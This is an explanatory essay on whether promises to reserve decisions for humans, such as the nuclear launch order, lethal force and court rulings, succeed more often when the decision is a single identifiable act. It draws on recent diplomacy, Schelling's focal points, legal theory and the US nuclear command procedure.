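# Keeping decisions for humans: does it help if the decision is a single, identifiable act?

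## What have governments promised to leave to humans, and which promises succeeded?

As artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through armed forces and public offices, governments have promised to leave certain decisions to people. The best-known promise concerns nuclear weapons. When US president Joe Biden met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On other military uses of AI, they stressed only that their countries should weigh the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently.

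Two years later, a broader attempt fell short when a week-long conference in Geneva closed in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, a large majority (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The parties settled on a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

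People who followed the talks disagree about how bad this result was. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Løvold (2026), whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, saw an instrument with no clear content and no settled legal status in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The mandate does not oblige any government to leave any decision to a human.

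The two November meetings are weak evidence that the narrow promise in Lima succeeded, and the wide one in Geneva failed, because one covered a single decision and the other covered many. In Lima two leaders approved a non-binding sentence, while in Geneva 128 governments, each with a veto, considered whether to start making law. Lima would probably have gone more smoothly even if the kind of decision made no difference.

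Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is far wider than a promise about nuclear weapons, and if Bessent is right, the two leaders made it while the diplomats in Geneva were still stuck. The evidence for it is thin, though. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep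 humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### What counts as a promise of this kind

A human-reservation commitment is a pledge, law, treaty or contract term under which a human rather than a machine must make a named kind of decision. The Lima sentence qualifies because it names the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is too general to qualify. A government could endorse it and then automate almost anything, as long as somebody could still switch the machine off.

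Demands made of other governments do not count as promises either. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to ensure that their weapons are under human control, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The 75 have given up such weapons, and the nine countries known or believed to have them boycotted the meeting.

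Promises to reserve decisions for humans matter most in three domains, the first of which is nuclear weapons. In each nuclear-armed state, a leader or a very small group holds the authority to order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, inform the leaders and carry their orders to the forces. AI could be used at any of these points, for instance to sort radar and satellite data before a president sees any of it. Most of the governments that have made a promise about nuclear weapons speak of "human control". The United States also speaks of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot take the action in question until a human authorises it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain,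 France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea.

In non-nuclear attacks, such as those using aircraft, drones or artillery, several people and machines are usually involved between detecting a possible target and striking it. Software already does some of the work in this process, called the sensor-to-shooter chain. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. Most of the world's governments have backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots announced in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but such resolutions do not bind the states that vote for them. Nearly 100 countries told the Geneva conference that they wanted to negotiate a ban on weapons that kill without a human giving the final order to fire. The United States was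 among those that opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations.

Court rulings attract less attention, and diplomats have little to do with them. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial, how long a sentence should be, and who wins a lawsuit. Before the judge formally decides, a computer may have supplied a risk score (a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a hearing), a summary of the file, or a draft of the ruling. These are upstream inputs, meaning information, scores, recommendations or drafts that shape a decision before a human formally makes it. National legislatures have passed ordinary laws that reserve decisions for judges, and France's data protection act has contained such a rule since 1978.

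### Four stages of success

Whether these promises "succeeded" depends on what one asks of them. A commitment can get through any of four stages.

1. Adoption: a government, or several together, makes the commitment.
2. Specificity: the wording is exact enough that an observer who knew the facts could say that somebody had broken it.
3. Legal force: the commitment is binding in law, so that a breach is unlawful and not merely embarrassing.
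4. Observance: the people under the commitment go on making the decision themselves, in substance as well as by signature.

This order is usual but not guaranteed. A parliament can enact a rule too vague for anyone to break, and a government can honour an informal promise for decades.

| Domain | Adopted? | Specific enough to break? | Legally binding? | Kept in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | Yes, in some form, by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states | Only at the core: handing the launch decision to a machine would be a breach, but the status of AI in warning and planning is unclear | No treaty; a statement of policy in US law | Unknown, with no agreed way to check |
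| Use of lethal force | No common commitment; the Trump–Xi agreement rests on the American account | No agreed wording | No treaty | Nothing in common to keep yet |
| Court rulings | Yes, in some countries | Depends on the statute | Yes, in some countries, and in France for decades | Hard to tell, since a judge can sign what a score or draft has in effect settled |

Governments have made nuclear pledges but done little to define or enforce them. The US pledge has survived a change of party in the White House, and the Trump administration restated the principle in May 2026. But the Arms Control Association calls the consensus "broad but loose". It reports that governments have no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to enforce the principle. The item closest to binding law on the association's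 list is a passage in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. In it, Congress declared as a matter of policy, without imposing a prohibition, that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions.

Governments can agree in principle that humans should control lethal force without committing to it. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it regards human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint. The Arms Control Association notes that in the same document, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements because, it said, they have no clear definition in international law. Russia's motive is open to doubt, but a state that accepts the idea and rejects every available wording has not reached even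 the first stage in a way other states can rely on.

Measured by legal force, governments have gone furthest in leaving court decisions to humans, although courts get the least attention at summits. The nuclear promise is therefore not the only one that worked, and broader promises have not all stalled. Among promises between states, however, the nuclear one has won the widest acceptance from the governments whose conduct it concerns.

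### The hypothesis

One possible explanation lies in the decision itself. A leader who orders the use of nuclear weapons seems to perform one act at a specific moment. A drone unit's strike, or a court's sentence based on a thick file of reports, seems to take shape gradually. Decision discreteness is the degree to which a decision is one identifiable act, by an identifiable person at an identifiable time, separable from the steps that feed into it and carry it out. The hypothesis is that the more discrete a decision is, the more likely a commitment to reserve it for humans is to succeed.

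Since success has four stages, this is really two claims.

- The agreement claim: when a decision is more discrete, governments are more likely to adopt a commitment about it, to word it precisely and to make it law. This covers the first three stages.
- The keeping claim: once a commitment exists, the people under it are more likely to go on making the decision themselves when the decision is more discrete. This covers the fourth.

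Either claim could be true without the other. Governments might find it easy to reserve the launch order for humans because doing so leaves them free to automate the warning systems and the war plans. The agreement claim would then hold, but the keeping claim might still fail, because a president who has minutes to act on a machine's assessment, and no other source to check it against, may be deciding very little. Conversely, governments might need twenty years to agree on rules for a decision with many steps, and then observe those rules well because reaching agreement had required them to spell out each step.

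The court statutes are a problem for the agreement claim. If rulings take shape gradually, legislatures should have found them hard to reserve, yet some did so decades ago. A defender can answer that a ruling, whatever went into it, ends in a judgment with a date and a judge's name on it, and so is more discrete than a military strike. That may well be right, but anyone testing the hypothesis has to judge how discrete a decision is from features they can check without knowing how the promise about it fared. Otherwise they can adjust their judgment to fit the outcome, and the hypothesis can never fail.

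If the Shenzhen agreement exists as Bessent described it, it is evidence both for and against the agreement claim. It covers a huge range of military activity, which the claim implies should be difficult to agree on. But Bessent's phrase refers only to the launch of a "major" operation, as though he were looking for a single moment to attach the promise to. The promise also requires only that a human be "involved", which is less than requiring that a human decide.

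None of the works cited here tests either claim directly. They record what governments said, signed or refused to sign, and the explanation is an interpretation made afterwards. Three domains are too few to settle it, particularly because they also differ in how many parties had to agree, whether each had a veto, and whether the result was to be a sentence in a communiqué or a statute. A proper test would rate the discreteness of each decision across a large number of commitments, without reference to the result, and check whether the ratings predicted how far each commitment got. For now, the hypothesis is a conjecture that fits some of the cases.

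### Why it matters if human influence erodes slowly

The question especially matters to people who worry more about a slow loss of human influence than about a sudden seizure of power by machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of that worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably content. Once AI can replace people, that need disappears, and people's deliberate control weakens as a result. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

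Competition is enough to make this happen, even if no machine plots it. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that lets its AI systems decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, where those that resist eventually give way to those that do not. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this sort and traces them to a shared assumption that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. But one can think the pressure to take humans out of decisions is real without believing that the process ends in catastrophe.

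A commitment to reserve a decision for humans seems a natural way to limit that pressure, since it keeps the decision with a person even when a machine would be faster or cheaper. If the hypothesis is right and only discrete decisions are easy to reserve, such commitments can protect the launch order and perhaps the signed judgment. But most of the erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe happens through decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use. Firms make millions of these, and no government is likely to write a treaty about any one of them. Even a reserved decision is exposed, because competition can still push machines into the work that informs it, and a leader or judge may keep the final say long after losing most of their influence over the outcome. If the hypothesis is false, and legislatures can reserve gradual decisions as well as discrete ones,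 such commitments could protect a good deal more.

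## What makes a decision discrete, and why would that help a promise about it?

How discrete a decision is can be hard to rate without looking at what happened to the promise about it. The definition combines several properties, and a decision can have some without the others, so it is better to ask about each one separately.

- One act: does a single act settle the matter, so that the outcome was open before it and fixed afterwards unless somebody reverses it?
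- One authorised person: does a law or standing order name the person who may perform that act?
- One moment: could a clerk write down the time at which it happened?
- Separability from upstream inputs: if somebody took away the scores, summaries and recommendations, could the same person still make the decision reasonably well?
- Separability from execution: is deciding a different event from carrying the decision out, so that one could happen without the other?

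A sixth property is rarity. Outsiders can scrutinise each instance of a rare decision, and officials are more likely to keep a full record of it. Rarity is not strictly part of discreteness, though, because a decision can be a single, identifiable act and still happen a thousand times a day.

Four decisions from outside the three domains show how the answers can come apart. The ratings are rough.

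| Decision | One act? | One person? | One moment? | Rare? | Separable from inputs? | Separable from execution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A president pardons a prisoner | Yes, a signature | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Partly, since staff sift the petitions | Yes |
| A central bank committee sets the interest rate | Yes, a vote | No | Yes | Several times a year | Hardly, since members lean on staff forecasts | Yes |
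| A train driver pulls the emergency brake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since the driver can see the track | No |
| A school makes a pupil repeat a year | On paper | Often several teachers | On paper | No | Hardly, since it rests on a year of marks | Yes |

The interest-rate vote happens at a time anyone can look up, but committee members would have little to base their votes on without forecasts. The train driver needs no forecast, but pulling the brake is both the decision and its execution, so a machine that took over the braking would also take over the decision.

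Separability from inputs is the hardest property to measure, because every decision-maker relies on some inputs. One way to test it is to plant errors in the machine's recommendations and count how many the human catches. Someone who approves the planted errors as readily as the sound advice is adding very little. This test is better than checking how often the human agrees with the machine, since a good judge and a good tool would agree most of the time anyway.

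It is safer to rate rarity separately from discreteness. An office that makes a decision once in a generation saves almost no labour by automating it, so it may keep the decision human only because it has little reason to automate. If rarity counted as part of discreteness, a reader might conclude that discreteness helped governments keep promises they had little reason to break.

### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

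In most negotiations there are many deals that both sides would prefer to no deal. Each side would give a little more ground if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so it is not obvious why they ever stop haggling. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) that they stop where each expects the other to expect them to stop. These places, called focal points, tend to stand out to all parties for some plain reason, such as a round number, a precedent or a river, so the parties can converge on them without detailed bargaining. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep retreating.

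One of Schelling's examples is poison gas in the Second World War. He says flatly that nobody used it, which overlooks Japan's use of gas in China, but the main European armies did keep it off the battlefield. An agreement to use "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where, against whom and with what warning, while "no gas" avoided those questions and was a limit each side could guess the other would think of too. Schelling also proposed a thought experiment in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others, and that the rest would match few or none. He had tried simpler puzzles of this kind on small groups.

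On this view, "no machine may give the order" resembles "no gas", while "machines may help, but not too much" resembles "some gas". But Schelling developed the argument mainly for enemies who cannot talk to each other. He thought a conspicuous line still influenced enemies who could talk, though less strongly, and diplomats drafting a treaty have years to talk.

The other qualification, which matters more, is that a line can stand out even when the decisions it covers are not discrete. "No gas" stood out, although thousands of officers on several fronts could have chosen to use gas at any time and in any quantity. "No software at any step" would likewise be a good focal point for a decision with ten steps, but hardly any government would accept it, because it would have to give up its databases and spreadsheets. So a discrete decision may help for a less elegant reason than Schelling's, which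 is that it offers a line that is both conspicuous and easy to accept.

Legal scholars draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when someone works out their content. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, and courts do it for a standard afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them.

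"A human must give the order" is close to a rule, while "humans must keep meaningful control" is a standard. Standards work fairly well inside a country, where judges decide case by case what they require. Between governments, there is often no judge with the power to do this, so a standard may stay vague. This favours decisions that a rule can cover, and a rule about a single act is short.

Kaplow's analysis only partly supports discreteness, however. The effort of writing a rule is easier to justify when the rule will apply often, so rarity ought to count in favour of a standard. (For a decision that might destroy a city, though, a court's interpretation of the standard could come too late.) Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated law, so a rule can be complicated. Legislators could write one for a decision with many steps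 by listing what a human must do at each, although a rule for a discrete decision would be easier to write.

### Ten steps in ten years

In an invented case, a city promises that "humans decide" whether to evict tenants from its public housing, but nobody writes that longer rule. The city's housing office handles each case in ten steps.

1. Collect payment records and complaints.
2. Pick out the tenancies that need a review.
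3. Check the records for mistakes.
4. Summarise the file.
5. Find the rules that apply.
6. Judge whether the tenant broke them.
7. List the possible responses, from a warning to eviction.
8. Recommend one.
9. Write the decision and the reasons for it.
10. Sign it.

Each year the office hands one step to software, in that order. Officials do everything at the start and nothing after ten years. The city broke its promise at some point in between, but it is hard to say when.

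A purist would say the promise was broken in year 1, though few people think that a database breaks a promise about who decides. Year 2 is arguable, because from then on the software alone determines which tenants need no human review. A tenant's lawyer would probably choose year 6, when a machine first finds somebody at fault, or year 8, when it first chooses the penalty. The city's lawyer would argue for year 10, because an official signed every eviction until then. Each of these answers has some merit. This is the boundary problem, the difficulty of saying where the reserved decision begins and ends, and so which uses of AI would break the commitment.

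The order in which the steps are automated matters too. If the office had automated the signature first and left the other nine steps alone, the city's lawyer would have had to admit a breach in year 1, when officials were still doing all the thinking.

A numerical limit would not help much. If the city promised to automate no more than five steps, somebody would ask in year 6 why the limit was five, and the city would have the same problem as Schelling's negotiator at 49 per cent. The office could also merge two steps into one, then automate another without exceeding the limit.

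Some decisions have only one step. A night porter at a hostel, for example, looks at whoever has rung the bell and either opens the door or does not. If the hostel promises that a human decides, it breaks the promise on the night it replaces the porter with an automatic lock, so the date of the breach is easy to identify.

The porter's decision may not stay that simple, though. The hostel could install a camera that matches faces against a list of past troublemakers and shows the porter a red or green light. The decision would then rely partly on the camera, which it didn't when the hostel made its promise, and after a few months of green lights the porter may stop looking at the person arriving. Any rating of how discrete a decision is therefore needs a date, because new technology can turn one step into several.

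The city could have avoided the argument by promising that officials would carry out steps 6, 8 and 10. Everyone could then have agreed that it broke its promise in year 6. But someone at the city would have needed to know in advance which steps mattered, and to persuade the housing office to give up the savings.

### Finding somebody to blame

Promises also need people who will protest when someone breaks them. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that campaigners did best on issues where vulnerable people suffered bodily harm and a short, clear causal chain led to someone responsible. A torturer is therefore an easier target for a campaign than the world economy, even if the world economy does more damage.

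If that is right, a campaign against a broken promise should work better when the promise was about a discrete decision. The story "a machine opened fire" has one causal step, while the story of the city's tenants has at least four: software picked out the file, other software summarised it, the summary left out a hospital stay, and a tired official signed.

Keck and Sikkink's finding supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Their causal chain links a culprit to an injury, not the steps within a decision. They also stress that activists construct these stories. The deaths behind the campaign against infant formula had many causes, including dirty water and poverty, but activists persuaded the public to focus on one, the companies' marketing. A skilful campaign may therefore make a complicated decision look simple, which is one more reason to rate discreteness before the campaign starts.

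Suppose the tenants do complain in year 9. Each official who automated a step can truthfully say that their step was small. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (2014, first published in 1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

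Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible, and his later work makes it awkward to cite him in support of the hypothesis. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds an official responsible for an outcome if the official's act or omission was a cause of it and the official acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He finds most of the usual excuses weak. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would, if it worked for one official, work for all the others, and no one would be responsible for something that people plainly did. Ignorance is often a weak excuse too, because a manager need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, not the particular mistake.

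He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Few people can say who caused all the environmental harm of an oil spill, but an inquiry may well find out who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, the housing office could name the person who let the software judge fault in year 6, and give the date, even though there is no good answer to who took eviction decisions away from humans.

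Inquiries often avoid naming culprits for reasons unrelated to how many people were involved. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson regards this as an understandable political calculation with serious drawbacks, because an account that leaves out individuals gives later officials poor guidance.

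Even so, he concedes that the damage an organisation does can exceed anything its members did individually. He proposes appointing independent, well-informed overseers who answer for how the organisation works and for changing it when it works badly, though he admits that the best-informed overseers tend to be the least independent. The city could appoint one official to approve every new piece of software in the eviction process and to answer for its combined effect. The decision would still have ten steps, but one person would be to blame. This counts against the hypothesis, because a government can supply the responsible person that the decision lacks.

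### A simple model of keeping a promise

A small model brings these arguments together. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. A party keeps its promise when

g < p × c

where g is what it gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that others recognise the breach as a breach, and c is what recognition costs it in lost trust, retaliation or embarrassment. This is a version of the standard economic account of why people obey rules. It ignores the fact that some people keep promises because they think they should.

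For a breach to be recognized, others have to learn what happened and then agree that it counts as a breach. So p is the chance that they learn what happened multiplied by the chance that they agree once they know. In this example, c is 100.

| Case | g | Others learn the facts | They agree it is a breach | p × c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete decision | 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80 | Keeps the promise |
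| Gradual decision | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Gradual decision, little to gain | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | Keeps it |
| Discrete decision, hidden from view | 20 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | Breaks it |

The top two rows differ only in whether observers can agree on what they saw, and this is where discreteness helps most. The bottom row shows a limit. Discreteness doesn't reveal what happens inside a secret computer system, and even a perfectly clear rule won't restrain anyone if nobody can tell who has broken it.

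The third row matters most for the hypothesis. A party with little to gain from breaking a promise keeps even a vague one, so somebody who knows only that a government kept its word cannot tell whether the decision was discrete (high p) or the government had little to gain (low g). To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need discrete decisions that governments badly want to automate, or gradual ones that they don't want to automate.

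The model also shows why erosion in small steps works. Suppose each of the first nine steps in the housing office saves the city 4, and the chance that anyone treats a given year's change as a breach is 2 per cent. The expected cost is 2 a year, so the city goes ahead every time. Over nine years it saves 36, and the chance that somebody objects successfully at any point is only about 17 per cent. If the city had tried to automate all nine steps at once, with a 60 per cent chance that people would recognise the breach, the expected cost would have been 60. That is well above the 36 it stood to save, so it would have left things as they were.

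Competition also tends to raise g over time, for the reasons that Kulveit and colleagues give in their account of gradual disempowerment. If g starts at 5 and doubles every two years, it passes the gradual decision's threshold of 8 in the second year but takes eight years to reach the discrete decision's threshold of 80. In this model, a clear line holds for longer, but it does not hold permanently unless p or c also rises.

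Discreteness may affect c too. Schelling thought that crossing a good limit is a dramatic act as well as an easy one to spot. It leaves both sides without an obvious next place to stop, so they risk ending up with no limit at all. Governments accused of a violation try to lower both p and c. Morse and Pratt (2019), who looked at accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, describe how an accused state first denies the allegation or calls the violation an accident, and then plays down its seriousness or recommits itself to the rules. Denial is harder when the promise concerned one act and there is a record of who performed it, but the state can still play down the seriousness about as easily as it could otherwise.

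### Stopping exactly at the line

With a clear line, people also know how far they may go. In 1930 the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of an oil company that sold gasoline to shrimp packers in Biloxi, Mississippi. The company had drawn up shipping papers naming a destination in Louisiana, hoping the sales would count as interstate commerce and escape Mississippi's tax. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes saw nothing wrong with the company's motive, writing that the very meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can".

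If a city promises only that a human will sign, it can automate the other nine steps without breaking its promise. It can do so openly, because reserving one step for humans implies that the rest may be automated. Under the vaguer promise that "humans decide", a cautious official might have stopped automating at step 6 for fear of a lawsuit. Altman and Miller study a similar problem in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A state threatening punishment can draw its red line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and they ask how the other side can exploit each line's weak points to get further while limiting the punishment.

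This serious objection counts much more against the keeping claim than against the agreement claim, since a promise that is easy to make because it does not restrict the earlier steps may protect very little.

The last step is arguably the most useful one to keep for a person, but only if that person has time, independent information and no reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Under those conditions, they can still say no and stop a disaster, whatever the software recommended.

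The oil company's case suggests a better reply, because the company lost. The Court upheld the tax because the packers already held the gasoline and could do what they liked with it, and the shipping papers served only to make a local sale look like an interstate one. A party may go as close to a legal limit as it likes, but it cannot cross the limit and then produce a document showing that it didn't. A judge could treat a signature that never changes an outcome in much the same way, though between governments there may be no judge to do so.

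A line can also weaken without anyone crossing it. Schelling observed that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons rested on shared expectations, and that a country could erode the distinction by acting as though it did not believe in it, for example by using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours. Something similar could happen in the housing office. By year 9 the officials who sign the evictions no longer read the files, and somebody is bound to argue that signing is just one more step, which the software could do with fewer clerical errors.

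How much this matters depends mostly on whether the decision is separable from upstream inputs, one of the properties given at the start. If a named person performs a single act at a recorded time, a promise about that act is easy to word and a breach is easy to recognise. But the person is in a position to disagree with the machine only if they could have reached a decision without it.

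## Is a decision to use nuclear weapons really a single act?

The public knows more about how the United States would order a nuclear strike than about any other country's procedure, so it is the easiest to analyze. The president alone may give the order, but it comes near the end of a long sequence of steps. How much others have decided by then depends on who started the sequence. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president, because sensors have reported incoming missiles, from cases in which the president wakes the military, because he wants to strike first.

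The table below follows a case in which the military wakes the president. The timings come from Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), former missile launch officer Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers.

| Step | What happens | Time | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Officers choose targets and write strike options, following the president's guidance | Long before the crisis | Upstream input |
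| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines | Almost at once after launch | Upstream input |
| Assessment | Warning crews report how confident they are that it is an attack | First few minutes; radars can add confirmation after about 10 | Upstream input |
| Conference | Officers and advisers join a secure call and bring in the president | Minutes after launch, if the attack looks massive | Upstream input |
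| Briefing | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options | As little as 30 seconds | Upstream input |
| Choice | The president picks an option, asks for another or does nothing | Six minutes or less in some cases; under ten by other estimates | Decision |
| Authentication | The president proves his identity with a code card | Seconds | Completes the decision |
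| Transmission | A Pentagon command centre encrypts the order and sends it | One or two minutes | Execution |
| Launch | Crews check the codes and fire | Land-based missiles within five minutes of the president's order, submarines after about 15 | Execution |

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. American land-based missiles need up to five minutes to launch, so if the president wants to fire them before the attack destroys them, the order must go out by about minute 25. Radar confirmation may come at around minute 10, which leaves about 15 minutes to find the president, get him to a secure line, brief him and let him decide. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast could arrive in half the time, and the order would then have to go out by about minute 10.

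A president doesn't have to meet this deadline, because American submarines might well survive an attack and he could retaliate later. When the president contacts the military first, there is no deadline, and officers have time to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have started by asking his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons.

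### One person, one order

On paper, few government decisions are closer to a single act than a US president's order to use nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president, and the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

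The procedure also marks when discussion becomes decision-making. Advisers first meet in an emergency conference, which becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference" once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. The order that follows is only about 150 characters long and includes the chosen plan and the time of launch. It would be easy to record when the president gave it.

Carrying out the decision is a separate event, involving different people in different places, but they have very little left to decide. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse. Strategic Command could try to cancel the order, but Blair thinks the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

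The decision is also extremely rare. The United States attacked two cities with nuclear weapons in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. Nobody would overlook a third attack, which seems to give a promise about nuclear use another advantage.

The visibility of a nuclear explosion helps less than it seems to, because people could see that a weapon had exploded without knowing whether a person or a machine had ordered the launch. A government could also give a machine that authority and keep the arrangement secret for years without using it. The launch order may therefore resemble the hidden, discrete decision in the earlier model, where a clear promise did not prevent a breach.

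### Who decided in 1945?

The two nuclear attacks that have taken place are hard to trace to a single decision. Harry Truman learned of the bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, gave him a memo written on the assumption that the United States would use the bomb against Japan when it was ready. In July, Groves drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. The order gave the air commander some freedom over the date and over which of four cities to bomb. It also covered later bombs, which were to be used as soon as they were ready.

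The documents that Knight-Boyle reviews suggest that Truman inherited a plan already under way, although he insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his. She stresses, however, that he could have stopped the bombings and chose not to.

Truman took control over nuclear use in August 1945, and in 1948 the National Security Council put in writing that the decision belonged to the president. The role of single decision-maker was therefore created by officials and is not inherent in nuclear weapons. They created it after the first two bombs had fallen, partly to keep generals from using more, and later presidents were free to share the authority again.

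### What the president would have to go on

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), he could not be sure, but he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarms.

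Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His superiors might have held back even if he had called the warning genuine, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, made the judgement that counted that night, and it was about whether the warning was genuine, a step before any decision to launch.

According to Blair, American officers also dismissed false alarms, so even the most serious ones of the Cold War never reached a US president. He adds that this had changed by 2018. There were more missile launches to track, they were harder to assess, and officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions.

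In practice, keeping a human in the loop has meant more than having a leader make the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that the phrase has historically covered the people who verify and analyse information from warning systems.

If a warning does reach the president, he may have little left to do except approve or refuse. Blair describes a practice called "jamming", in which the military presses the president to authorise retaliation quickly, and says it was still normal in nuclear exercises. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said the system pushed presidents towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. The president chooses mainly from a book of prepared options, which officials simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use in a hurry. A former military aide compared the result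 to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can prepare a small new option fairly quickly in a crisis, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons.

Other analysts are less worried, according to the Congressional Research Service. They argue that the ability to launch promptly is not inherently dangerous, since the president can always wait, and that no president is likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. This is persuasive for a single ambiguous signal when tensions are low, but less so during a war with another nuclear power, when an attack would seem plausible and the president might lose the land-based missiles by waiting.

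Approving a launch also depends far more on the information the president receives than refusing one does. A president who has resolved never to launch on a warning alone can refuse without any satellite data, while one who approves relies on that data for nearly everything, including the belief that there is an attack to respond to.

### Deciding years in advance

Leaders have also authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance, which separates their decision from the moment of use. In April 1956, Dwight Eisenhower gave US air defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach the president. He gave these permissions because the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send orders to its forces.

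From 1957 to 1968, another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed the orders in October 1968, at a meeting where every adviser recommended it. Presidents gradually withdrew the remaining advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the last known formal case ended in 1992, according to Knight-Boyle.

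If a commander had fired under Eisenhower's instructions, it would be hard to say who had decided. Eisenhower set the conditions in 1959, and the commander would have judged whether they applied, perhaps years later and under another president.

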